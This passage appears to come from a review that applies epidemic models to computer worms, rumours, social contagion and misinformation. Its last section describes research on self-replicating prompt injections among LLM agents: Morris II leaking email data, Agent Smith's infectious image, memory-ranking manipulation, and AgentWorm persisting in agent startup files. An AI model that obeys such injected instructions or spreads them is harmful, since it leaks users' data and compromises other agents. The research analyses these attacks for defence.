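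They chose these values to match the data, so a good match is weaker evidence than it looks, and the 60% figure depends on those values. The evidence for saturation was also weak. Staniford and colleagues had scaled the top of their curve to the highest observed probe rate, and a curve scaled this way levels off at 100% of the vulnerable machines whatever the true share is. The evidence for including recovery is stronger, since more than 150,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight.

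Code Red became active again on August 1, and this time the fitted β was 0.7. The code had not changed and β is proportional to N, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly under 40% of the vulnerable machines remained and that owners had fixed the rest. Moore, Shannon and Brown had been testing random samples of the July victims, and found that only 32% were patched when the worm returned. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day, 77% of the July figure. The estimate of patching from the fitted rate therefore seems to have been much too high, perhaps because other things had also slowed the worm.

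Counting infected addresses could overstate the number of infected machines, because internet providers reassigned addresses and the same machine could be counted many times. Moore, Shannon and Brown saw two million infected addresses between August 2 and August 16, but never more than about 143,000 active in any ten-minute period.

### Slammer and the limits of bandwidth

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began infecting Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003. The worm fitted into one 404-byte packet. An infected machine could send packets without waiting for replies, whereas Code Red had to wait for each connection to succeed or time out. Machines infected with Slammer averaged about 4,000 probes a second early on, compared with roughly 11 for Code Red.

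Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. They gave Slammer's infection rate, β, as 7 per minute. The published 8.5 seconds is close to 1/β, the average time one infected machine needs to find another, and the 37 minutes for Code Red is likewise 1/β for a rate of 1.6 per hour. Under exponential growth, however, the doubling time is ln 2/β, so the true doubling times were probably nearer 6 seconds and 26 minutes. Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red by either calculation.

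The mechanism again gives a fair estimate of the rate. With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula predicts 4.2 infections per minute. The measured value was higher, as expected if 75,000 was an undercount, and flaws in Slammer's random number generator did keep the monitors from detecting some infected machines.

The logistic curve fitted very well for the first few minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) showed in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the probe rate then abruptly levelled out, because the worm had filled many networks' internet links and some networks had failed under the load. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million a second, but it peaked at just over 55 million. New infections increasingly competed with older ones for the same links, so β fell as the outbreak grew. The slowdown came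 too late to protect many machines, and Slammer had infected over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

### How fast and how widely defences had to act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways of containing a worm like Code Red. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, so detecting the worm once is enough to block every copy. To keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines for a day, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes of each infection, and content filtering had to act within two hours of the first infection.

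The 20-minute limit follows from the epidemic threshold, R0 = 1. Blacklisting ends a machine's infectious period after the reaction time, so R0 is the infection rate β multiplied by that time. At the simulated β of 3.0 per hour, R0 falls below 1 when the reaction time is under 20 minutes. At the slower rates fitted to the real outbreak, the limit would have been 33 to 37 minutes.

Defenders have less time to contain a faster worm. At 100 probes a second, they had to blacklist within 3 minutes or filter within 18 minutes to hold infections to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to begin within about 2 minutes. Slammer was faster than that, and network operators took up to an hour to filter it. The filters removed much of the unwanted traffic, but nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

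These limits apply when every machine takes part. With more realistic coverage and a reaction time of two hours, filtering at the edges of 75% of customer networks still let Code Red reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them.

A fast worm could spread widely even when filters covered almost every path. Filters at the 100 best-connected providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, yet a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of those machines within a day, however quickly the filtering started. At that speed, blocking 98.9% of probes lowers β from about 30 per hour to 0.33 per hour, so the number of infected machines could still double more than 11 times in a day.

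Limiting the total number of probes each machine could send would spare defenders from having to react faster than a worm spreads. The formula for β implies that a Code Red machine needed about 11,900 probes on average to hit one vulnerable address. Cutting off every machine before it reached that number would have kept R0 below 1, whether the probes took minutes or weeks. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, used a branching process, which accounts for chance in the early infections, to derive an automatic strategy for stopping a worm before it spreads widely.

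Patching is the closest equivalent to vaccination, and in these models it had to be nearly universal to stop a worm. At β = 1.8, a machine left infected for a day would infect 43 others in a fully susceptible population, so stopping the worm by patching machines at random would require 98% coverage. Microsoft had released the patch for Code Red more than three weeks before the July 19 outbreak, and the patch for Slammer about six months before that worm appeared. Both outbreaks grew because too few owners had installed the patches.

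Protecting hubs makes the most sense for email viruses such as Melissa and Love Bug, which sent themselves to the contacts in each victim's address book. Those links run one way, so the most useful people to protect are those who appear in many address books and have long ones themselves. Zou and colleagues cite simulations by Wang and others in which selective immunization significantly slowed a virus on clustered and tree-like networks. They doubted that this would apply to worms like Code Red, which could reach any internet address directly and had no hubs to protect.

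### What ended the outbreaks

Code Red stopped spreading on July 20 because its author had programmed it to stop on the 20th of each month. Machines with wrong clocks kept it alive until August 1, when its code allowed it to spread again. An unrelated worm called Code Red II then competed with it for the same servers until Code Red II shut down on October 1, also as programmed. People found these dates by reading the worms' code, and as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, no epidemic model could have predicted them.

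The forecast that patching would shrink later outbreaks was right about the direction, but the patching was partly a response to the worm. Among the July victims, the share with the patch rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. It doubled from 32% to 64% only after the worm came back. A model with a fixed recovery rate would not capture this response, while the two-factor model at least makes protection depend on how many machines have been infected.

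### Why the models worked as well as they did

Because worms made exact copies of themselves, Staniford and colleagues could compare the July and August rates, and a content filter needed only one signature. Moore, Shannon and colleagues note that a polymorphic worm, which changes its code as it spreads, could need a new signature for every infected machine. Filtering would then be no better than blacklisting, and defenders of the simulated network would have 20 minutes to respond instead of two hours.

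Vulnerability was close to a yes-or-no property. A single probe immediately infected an unpatched server running the targeted software, while no number of probes could infect a patched one. A model could therefore describe most of what was relevant about the population with one number, N.

Researchers could also measure the rate of contact. They watched large blocks of unused addresses, where almost any incoming traffic was suspicious, and scaled up what they saw to the whole internet. This worked for worms that probed at random, because they were equally likely to hit any address. Code Red II sent seven of every eight probes to addresses near its own, and Staniford and colleagues found it much harder to model. Nimda, another worm of 2001, spread in at least five ways, including through email and infected web pages, so no single probe rate described it.

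A patch gave lasting immunity against any worm that used the same flaw. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, which was held only in working memory, but left the machine open to reinfection. On July 19, probes were so frequent that some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

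## The record from rumours, misinformation and human behaviour

Epidemic models are harder to apply to ideas than to computer worms, because researchers can rarely count a person's exposures or tell in advance who is vulnerable. In *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, Goffman and Newill (1964) applied the models to how ideas spread. Later that year, in *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) warned that rumours might not behave like diseases even in broad outline, because the outcome depends on why people stop spreading them.

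### Why a rumour can lack a threshold

Daley and Kendall's model has three states. Ignorants have not heard the rumour, spreaders pass it on, and stiflers know it but have stopped telling people. A spreader who meets an ignorant turns them into a spreader, but one who meets someone already aware of the rumour may lose interest and become a stifler.

Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers. If β is the rate at which spreaders convert ignorants and α the rate at which meeting informed people stops them, then in a well-mixed population

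dx/dt = −βxy
dy/dt = βxy − αy(y + z)
dz/dt = αy(y + z)

In the SIR model, infected members recover at a constant rate γ. In the rumour model, the recovery rate is α(y + z), which is close to zero at the start because hardly anyone knows the rumour. Early growth is therefore dy/dt ≈ βy, so the rumour spreads however small β is.

Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the final share of ignorants:

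x = e^(−(1 + β/α)(1 − x))

This is the SIR final-size equation with R0 replaced by 1 + β/α, which is always above 1. If α = β, the rumour reaches about 80% of people. If β is a tenth of α, it still reaches 18%.

The threshold returns if spreaders also forget the rumour at a constant rate γ, since early growth is then (β − γ)y. Language model agents that lose their context when a session ends would forget in this way. A sparse network can also restore the threshold, because at least one of a spreader's few neighbours, the one it heard the rumour from, already knows it. Suppose spreaders contact neighbours at random and stop as soon as they reach an informed one. In a large network with few short loops, a spreader with three neighbours tells 0.89 others on average, so the rumour dies out. With four neighbours the average is 1.22 and the rumour can grow.

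### Fitting the models to ideas and online posts

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, in *The power of a good idea*, fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a calculation method that physicists adopted after the Second World War. They searched the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams. Citations were a poor measure of use, because some authors cited the original papers without using the method and others used it without citing them.

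The number of adopters was still rising in all three countries when the data ended, after six to eight years. Physics departments were expanding, so new susceptible people kept arriving. Recovery was hard to define, since a physicist could leave a field that used the diagrams and come back later. In the fitted models, the idea had a long lifetime, unlike most epidemics.

Some of the models added an exposed state (E) for people still absorbing the idea and a sceptic state (Z) for people who had rejected it. Together with the susceptible and infected states, these make up the SEIZ model, which Jin and colleagues applied to news and rumours on Twitter in 2013. SEIZ has more rates to adjust than a simpler model, so it should fit a curve of tweets more closely. A closer fit is weak evidence for the sceptic state, because people who reject a rumour often post nothing.

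Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic*, estimated R0 for posts about COVID-19 on five platforms. Their data covered 1 January to 14 February 2020 and included 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments from 3.7 million users. They counted a user as infected once that user had started posting about the topic. They fitted the growth in the number of infected users with an SIR model and with EXP, a descriptive growth curve that assumes less about the mechanism.

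| Platform | R0 from EXP | R0 from SIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.4–1.5 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.4–1.5 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.6–1.7 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.7–2.1 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.0–2.6 | 110–160 |

The choice of model changed the estimate for Twitter by a factor of more than two. On Instagram the number of new authors jumped abruptly, and the SIR fit gave an R0 that Cinelli and colleagues considered far beyond any real epidemic. Posting on all five platforms changed around 20 January, when the World Health Organization issued its first report on the outbreak. Many users probably started posting because they had seen the news, not because they had seen another user's posts. A model that allows infection only through contact fits such a burst with a high R0. These estimates are better read as measures of how fast a topic grew than of how readily one user infected another.

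The SIR model also predicts a single peak, but *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) found several peaks in COVID-19 activity across linked online communities.

Cinelli and colleagues found that, within each platform, the number of posts linking to questionable sources grew in step with the number linking to reliable ones. But on Gab, a post linking to a questionable source drew 3.9 times as many reactions as one linking to a reliable source, while on Twitter the two drew about the same number. The study classified whole outlets, so a false story from a reliable outlet counted as reliable.

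The simplest way to add fact-checking is to let spreaders discover their mistake at some rate *v*. R0 then falls from β/γ to β/(γ + v). With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 per round, the number of spreaders stops growing once *v* reaches 0.25. A six-round delay in checking would let that number more than quadruple. *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (2026) includes such delays, along with random fluctuations and separate states for sceptical and fact-checked people.

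Adding more realistic psychology to the models has so far improved their fit only modestly. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) added terms for how people process persuasive messages, which reduced the error on one misinformation dataset by about 5.5%. In a second dataset, the modelled rumour peaked at 38% of the population, and corrections had little effect because most of the exposure had come early.

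### Thresholds and long ties

In the 1970s the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which each person joins a collective action, such as a riot, once the number of participants reaches that person's threshold. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) illustrates this with ten people whose thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all ten have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, so average susceptibility is a poor predictor of the outcome.

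Duncan Watts applied thresholds to networks by having each person adopt a behaviour once a certain fraction of their neighbours have. A single adopter can set off a large cascade only within a range of connectivity that Watts called the cascade window. A very sparse network has too few paths for the behaviour to spread widely, while in a very dense one each person has so many neighbours that one adopter among them makes little difference.

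Fractional thresholds can reverse the effect of hubs. The even network from the percolation example has 4 links per node, while in the hub network most nodes have 2 links and the hubs have 22. If a node adopts a behaviour when at least a quarter of its neighbours have, one adopting neighbour is enough for any node in the even network, so the behaviour spreads to virtually everyone. In the hub network, one is enough for a two-link node, but a hub needs six. When a two-link node adopts from one neighbour, its other link has only a 45% chance of leading to another two-link node, so chains of adoption soon reach hubs and stop. An ordinary infection, by contrast, spreads far more easily in the hub network than in the even one.

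Damon Centola and Michael Macy used similar reasoning in 2007 to question the value of long ties, the links that connect distant parts of a network. Long ties speed up a disease because one contact can start an outbreak somewhere new. They are less useful for spreading a behaviour that people adopt only after two neighbours have. In a ring where each person is linked to the two nearest people on either side, two adjacent adopters are enough to convert the next person along, and the behaviour spreads round the whole ring. A long tie to the far side gives the person there only one exposure, which is too few to convert them. If the long tie replaced a local one, it may also have removed the second exposure that someone nearby needed.

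Some behaviours need wide bridges to spread, meaning several overlapping links between one neighbourhood of a network and the next. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) explains that the usual measures of distance and centrality therefore predict the paths of these behaviours poorly. An immunization strategy that relies on those measures could protect the wrong people.

### Centola's experiment

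Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the argument on 1,528 volunteers from health websites. Each had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour was registering for an online health forum open only to participants, so advertising and news could not influence the decision. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to join.

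Centola ran six three-week trials, each with a pair of networks of 98, 128 or 144 people apiece, and assigned participants to positions at random. In the clustered network, a person's buddies were often buddies of one another. Centola rewired the links in the random network to remove this overlap while keeping everyone's number of buddies the same. The first invitations came from one randomly chosen position.

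On average, the behaviour reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register, and a third raised the likelihood further, but by less. Further invitations had no significant effect, although few people received that many.

Two independent chances to persuade someone are better than one, so the effect of a second invitation doesn't by itself prove that people needed reinforcement. The comparison between clustered and random networks is stronger evidence. If exposures had acted independently, the behaviour should have spread at least as well in the random networks, because clustering sends more of the invitations to people who have already received one.

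Some people registered after a single invitation, so reinforcement helped but was not necessary. Reinforcement was also associated with greater commitment. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Joining a website is easy, and Centola expected clustering to matter more for behaviours that take time or cause discomfort, such as dieting.

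Simulations by Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, support the idea that the burden of adopting a behaviour affects how it spreads. In their model, a new norm competes with an established one, and people sometimes copy their neighbours and sometimes choose the norm that benefits them more. The model does not assume either simple or complex contagion. When the new norm imposed little burden and people were not very conformist, it spread like a simple contagion and clustering made little difference. When the burden was heavy and conformism was strong, the norm grew slowly at first and did better if the early adopters were clustered together. Shortcuts across the network sometimes sped up the new norm's spread and sometimes slowed it by helping the old norm compete.

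### Simple contagions that look complex

Researchers who can't assign people to networks usually plot an adoption curve, which shows the probability of adopting a behaviour against the number of peers who have adopted it, *n*. If exposures act independently, the curve is 1 − (1 − β)^n, where β is now the chance that one peer transmits the behaviour in a given period. This curve rises fastest at the start, so an S-shaped curve, with a slow start and a steep middle, looks like evidence of reinforcement.

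Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, show that a mixture of simple contagions can produce the same S-shape. They simulated 256 people in two communities, with β = 0.01 in one and 0.04 in the other. Someone with one infected neighbour most likely belonged to the first community, where infection was rare, and had a 1% chance of catching it. Someone with ten infected neighbours most likely belonged to the second and had a 34% chance. The curve for the pooled communities therefore climbs to about 34%, whereas ten independent exposures at 1% each would give only a 10% chance.

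*Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper result for groups of 20 with widely varying transmission rates. Every group followed a simple contagion, but the pooled data showed a sudden jump that resembled a threshold.

In simulations, Tang and colleagues could distinguish a population following one complex rule from a mixture of people following two simple rules. They fitted models with one or more adoption curves to part of the population and checked which best predicted the rest. Adding a second curve sharply improved the predictions for the mixture but not for the population following one complex rule. Nobody has yet identified such a mixture in real data, so it might explain past findings of complex contagion but doesn't refute them. It is less likely to explain Centola's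 network comparison, because random assignment kept receptive people from gathering in one part of a network. An experiment that pools agents running on different language models could also mistake a mixture of simple rules for complex contagion.

### Similar people adopt alike

Friends often resemble one another, a tendency known as homophily, so they may adopt the same thing without influencing each other. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured this effect in the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service. They had five months of adoption records from an instant messaging network of 27.4 million users, and 46 measures of each user's characteristics, behaviour and contacts.

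Adoption looked contagious in the raw data. The share of adopters was five times as high among adopters' contacts as among other users' contacts, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other. Aral and colleagues first compared users who had an adopter friend with randomly chosen users who had none. In the first two-week period, those with an adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt. The researchers then matched each of these users with one who had no adopter friend but, judging by the recorded characteristics, had been equally likely to have one. The ratio fell to about three.

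The random comparison gave estimates of influence roughly three to seven times as large as the matched one, depending on how many of a user's friends had adopted. Aral and colleagues report this as an overestimate of 300–700%. Influence could account for at most 49.8% of adoptions among users with adopter friends, and the true share may be lower because friends may also have been alike in ways the data didn't capture, or have seen the same advertisements.

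Matching also removed an apparent sign of complex contagion. In the random comparison, each additional adopter friend seemed to have a larger effect than the last. After matching, the effect of each additional friend stayed constant or shrank, because people with many adopter friends were already especially similar to those friends.

Better data can lower the estimate of peer influence further. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) inferred people's preferences from their earlier adoption decisions. Matching people on those preferences reduced the apparent effect of peers significantly more than matching on other observable characteristics. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) concluded that observational data can separate homophily from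 contagion only under strong assumptions. Random assignment avoids this problem, so a trial with 1,528 people can be more informative about influence than records of 27 million. Agents that run on the same model are an extreme case of similarity and may misbehave alike without any contact.

### What the shape of a cascade reveals

Researchers have also tried to infer how something spreads from the shape of its cascade, the tree of reposts from one original post. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) summarizes the best-known example, a study by Vosoughi and colleagues of stories verified as true or false on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. False stories travelled faster and reached more people than true ones, and their cascades were deeper and wider.

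When Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false news cascades of equal size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, the differences in shape largely disappeared. This is consistent with true and false news spreading by much the same mechanism, with false news being more infectious. A small increase in infectiousness can make cascades much larger. Raising R0 from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, doubles the average cascade from 5 members to 10, and larger cascades tend to be deeper and wider whatever their content.

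Matching cascades on size doesn't always remove the differences between them. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still had distinct shapes at equal size. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) also found that, after controlling for cascade size, true and false rumours differed in how individual retweets attracted further ones. False rumours gained relatively more retweets at greater depth in the cascade. Comparing only the overall shapes of cascades may therefore miss differences in how they grow at each step.

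The shapes of repost cascades are partly guesswork. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that Twitter and similar platforms credit every repost to the original author, so researchers have to infer who passed a post to whom, and the possible error grows with the size of the cascade.

### Prebunking as vaccination

Psychologists have borrowed the idea of vaccination to protect people against misinformation. Inoculation, or prebunking, warns people about misinformation before they encounter it and explains why it is misleading. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes issue-specific inoculation, which refutes a particular false claim, from technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognize tactics such as cherry-picking. The technique-based kind should also protect people against claims they have never seen.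 In one study the paper describes, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) made people less susceptible to climate misinformation by telling them about the scientific consensus and labelling the tactics in use.

When a study tests people only on false headlines, better judgement can't be distinguished from general distrust, because someone who rates true and false headlines as equally dubious will also score well. In an epidemic model, that person would no longer pass on a rumour, but might not pass on the correction either. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that a briefing can improve judgement without increasing general distrust. However, the evidence for inoculation alone is mixed. One study the paper cites found that inoculation and reminders to think about accuracy improved people's ability to tell true from false only when combined.

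Herd immunity is harder to reach when protection is partial and temporary. For a rumour with R0 = 2 and a warning that works on 60% of those who receive it, 83% of people must have a warning in effect at any time. If the effect lasts 60 days on average, people whose protection has lapsed would need a new warning within about 12 days, compared with 60 days for a warning that worked on everyone.

These figures assume that people's responses to a warning don't depend on whom they know. *When Truth Misleads* argues that people who distrust the institution behind a warning may dismiss it or even respond in the opposite way from what was intended. If these people mostly talk to one another, a rumour can keep circulating among them after the population as a whole has passed the herd immunity threshold.

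## Attack tests: prompts that copy themselves between agents

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of input, so an agent that reads an email or a web page may follow instructions hidden in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the hidden text also makes the agent copy it to places where other agents will read it, the text can spread much like a computer worm. Since 2024, several teams have built such self-copying prompts and released them among agents in closed test systems.

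### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented Morris II as the first worm aimed at applications built on generative AI. They tested it on email assistants they had written themselves, running on Gemini Pro and GPT-4. Each assistant stores incoming mail in a database and retrieves the most relevant messages when it drafts a reply. If it retrieves an infected message, the model copies the message's hidden prompt into the reply, along with private details from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply, and the cycle can repeat.

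To spread, the worm needed an assistant to retrieve the infected message and then copy its prompt. Retrieving more messages at a time made the first step more likely but the second less likely. When the Gemini assistant retrieved 5 to 15 messages, it copied the prompt and leaked data every time the infected message was among them, but that happened for only 5 to 10% of incoming emails. With 35 to 50 messages, it retrieved the infected one at least 65% of the time but copied and leaked in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread best when the number of messages was between these ranges, infecting a new assistant once in every two to five emails.

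Later tests used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a conference version of the work, reports that each infected client compromised 20 others within one to three days. That figure depends on how much mail the assistants handle, and the tests did not involve public email systems.

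### Agent Smith: the equations

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an altered image instead of text, and derived equations for its progress. Each agent in their simulations had an album of images. In every round, the software paired all the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album, so infection could pass only from questioner to answerer.

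Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the infected image, β the chance that a carrier infects a clean agent when asking it a question, and γ the chance per round that a carrier loses the image. Here β is a probability per chat, not the infection rate of the earlier equations.

1. A chat has an infected questioner and a clean answerer with probability c(1 − c), so it creates a new carrier with probability βc(1 − c).
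2. There are N/2 chats per round. On average, new carriers make up ½βc(1 − c) of the population.
3. Meanwhile, a share γ of the existing carriers recovers.

The share of carriers in the next round is therefore

c(t+1) = (1 − γ)c(t) + ½βc(t)(1 − c(t))

If the share changes little in each round, a differential equation approximates this recurrence:

dc/dt = ½βc(1 − c) − γc

This is the SIS model with an infection rate of β/2, because an agent asks the question in only half of its chats. R0 is β/(2γ). Write r = β/2 − γ for the early growth rate and K = 1 − 2γ/β for the steady level. When β is larger than 2γ, the solution is a logistic curve:

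c(t) = K / (1 + (K/c(0) − 1)e^(−rt))

When γ is at least β/2, the infected share falls to zero. When β is 0.8, for example, the outbreak dies out if carriers have at least a 40% chance of recovering in each round.

If the outbreak starts from one agent, c(0) is 1/N, and the time needed to reach a share *c* in a large population is

t ≈ (1/r)[ln N + ln(Kc/(K − c))]

The number of rounds needed to infect a population depends on its size N only through ln N. With β = 1 and γ = 0, Gu and colleagues calculate from the continuous equation that infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. The recurrence gives 17 more rounds, because the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.5 in each early round, compared with about 1.65 in the continuous equation.

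### Agent Smith: the simulations

The models in these 2024 tests were far weaker than those of 2026. Most agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images. Gu and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if it produced one particular harmful sentence word for word. In populations of 256 agents with albums of ten images, nearly all were infected by round 24. Ordinary prompt injections, in text or in an image, infected no agents.

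Their largest simulation had one million agents, and nearly all were infected before round 32. To save computation, it began with the image in the albums of 1,024 agents. The logistic curve depends on the starting share, so this run should look much like one with about a thousand agents and a single carrier. It therefore doesn't test whether the number of rounds needed grows with log N up to a million agents. According to the recurrence, starting from one agent would have added about 17 rounds.

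An agent recovers when newer images push the infected one out of its album. In one version of the attack, the share of agents showing the harmful behaviour at round 16 was 54% with albums of two images, 88% with six and 78% with ten. A larger album keeps the infected image longer, but it also contains more clean images that the agent might choose instead.

The results for albums of two images don't fit a constant recovery rate. An agent receives a new image every second round on average, so two clean images would push out an infected one in about four rounds, making γ roughly 1/4. Even with β = 1, the formula predicts a steady infected share of 50%, but in the simulations the share passed 90% around round 23. This is probably because most incoming images are infected when most agents are, so an agent rarely receives two clean ones in a row. Recovery therefore slows as the outbreak grows,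 and an estimate of γ from the first few rounds would make the outbreak look easier to stop than it is.

The infection spread faster when conversations were less diverse. At round 16, 91% of agents were infected when prompts produced short, similar exchanges, compared with 81% when prompts encouraged agents to play their characters at length. By round 24 the difference had almost disappeared. In the diverse conversations, some outbreaks failed when the image was altered only slightly. The image still passed readily from agent to agent, but many carriers stopped producing the harmful sentence or produced a close variant that the test did not count.

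In a population split equally between LLaVA-1.5 and a second model, InstructBLIP, nearly all agents of both kinds became infected. Gu and colleagues had designed the image to work on both models, so the result is weak evidence of how well mixing models would protect a population from an attacker who did not know which models it contained.

### Prompt Infection: is self-copying necessary?

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared self-replicating prompts with non-replicating ones. The test applications passed work down a line of agents. The first agent read an outside document containing the attack, and later agents did jobs such as planning, summarizing and editing. The self-replicating prompt made each agent pass on the whole attack, while the non-replicating prompt only made the first agent give the second a harmful command.

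Under global messaging, where every agent saw the full message history, self-replication raised the success rate of scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, the non-replicating prompt outperformed the self-replicating one by about 8% on average when there were more than three agents. Data theft required agents with different tools to find, pass on and send the data, and copying the prompt added another step where they could make mistakes.

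Under local messaging, where agents saw only part of the history from their predecessors, the self-replicating prompt was about 20% less successful, and the non-replicating prompt rarely compromised more than two agents. Local messaging is the better test of transmission, because with a shared history the first agent's message can infect the last agent even if every agent in between ignored it. With local messaging, a single failure to infect the next agent stops the attack, so if each agent infects the next with probability 0.9, the attack crosses five links only 59% of the time.

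GPT-4o was infected more often than the weaker GPT-3.5. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the prompt, whereas GPT-3.5 had more often copied it incompletely or made some other mistake. A more capable model may therefore be better both at recognizing an attack and at transmitting one it doesn't recognize.

Lee and Tiwari also released a self-replicating prompt in simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, which talked in random pairs and retrieved three memories at a time. Each town started with one infected agent. The number of infected agents followed a roughly logistic curve, and every agent was infected after an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and 10.7 turns in the town of 50. The model predicts that this time should grow with the logarithm of the town's size, but a straight line fits the results from the five town sizes at least as well. The range of sizes is too small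 to tell which relationship is right.

Whether an outbreak occurred depended on how the agents ranked their memories. The successful prompt manipulated the model that rated each memory's importance into giving the prompt 10 out of 10. Without this manipulation, but with the same agents and meetings, GPT-4o rated the prompt at about 2, other memories crowded it out, and the infection died out after three turns.

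### AgentWorm: an attack on a real agent program

The earlier tests used agents the researchers had built for the purpose. *AgentWorm* (2026) attacked an unmodified version of OpenClaw on a private network with simulated message channels. In each trial, an agent the researchers had infected tried to infect another. The attack succeeded if the target saved the worm's instructions in a file that loads at the start of every session, carried them out after a restart, and included the worm in a later reply.

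The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks. The worm could arrive through a web page, through a "skill" package that adds abilities to an agent, or as text in a direct message. The attack succeeded in 63% of all trials.

| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
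| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

In these results, the transmission probability varies with both the language model and the route of attack. GLM-5 was about as vulnerable as MiniMax-M2.5 to a skill package but much less vulnerable to a direct message. A population of GLM-5 agents might therefore resist an outbreak in a chat channel but not one that spreads through a skill marketplace.

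The 63% success rate probably understates how well the worm spreads, because a trial counted as a success only if the target also carried out the harmful task. Some agents refused the task but still passed on the worm. Averaged over the five models, 73% of targets included the worm in a later reply. For Kimi-K2.5, 55% of targets did so, while its success rate was 40%.

An infected agent could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns. Retries raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 54% to 78%, but GLM-5's only from 48% to 56%. If GLM-5's attempts had been independent, at least 86% of targets would have saved the worm's instructions within three tries, but only 64% did. The trials pooled easy and hard routes, so targets that had resisted once were mostly facing the hard ones. Treating attempts as independent, each with the average success rate, would therefore overestimate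 the effect of repeated contact.

The researchers ran 90 chains of up to five hops to see how far the worm could travel. The average chain reached 4.8 hops with skill packages (96% success per hop), 4.1 with web pages (86%) and 3.0 with direct messages (74%). Skill packages and web pages passed on a pointer to a fixed file, so the worm arrived intact each time. In direct messages, each agent rewrote the text, so the instructions became vaguer and an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer. If a worm degrades in this way, R0 measured at the first hop would be too high for later hops.

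None of the agents removed the worm on their own. In 90 further trials, the worm's instructions were still in the file after five restarts, so the recovery rate γ would be zero unless an operator or outside tool removed them.

*AgentWorm* projects an epidemic among 40,000 agents, assuming that each infected agent meets five others per cycle. At that rate, even an agent running Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, would infect two others per cycle, and about 95% of the population would eventually be infected if operators cleaned up 5% of infections per cycle. The success rates came from encounters of up to 24 turns, so five encounters per cycle could require as many as 120 turns, which is a lot of conversation. The researchers expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests.

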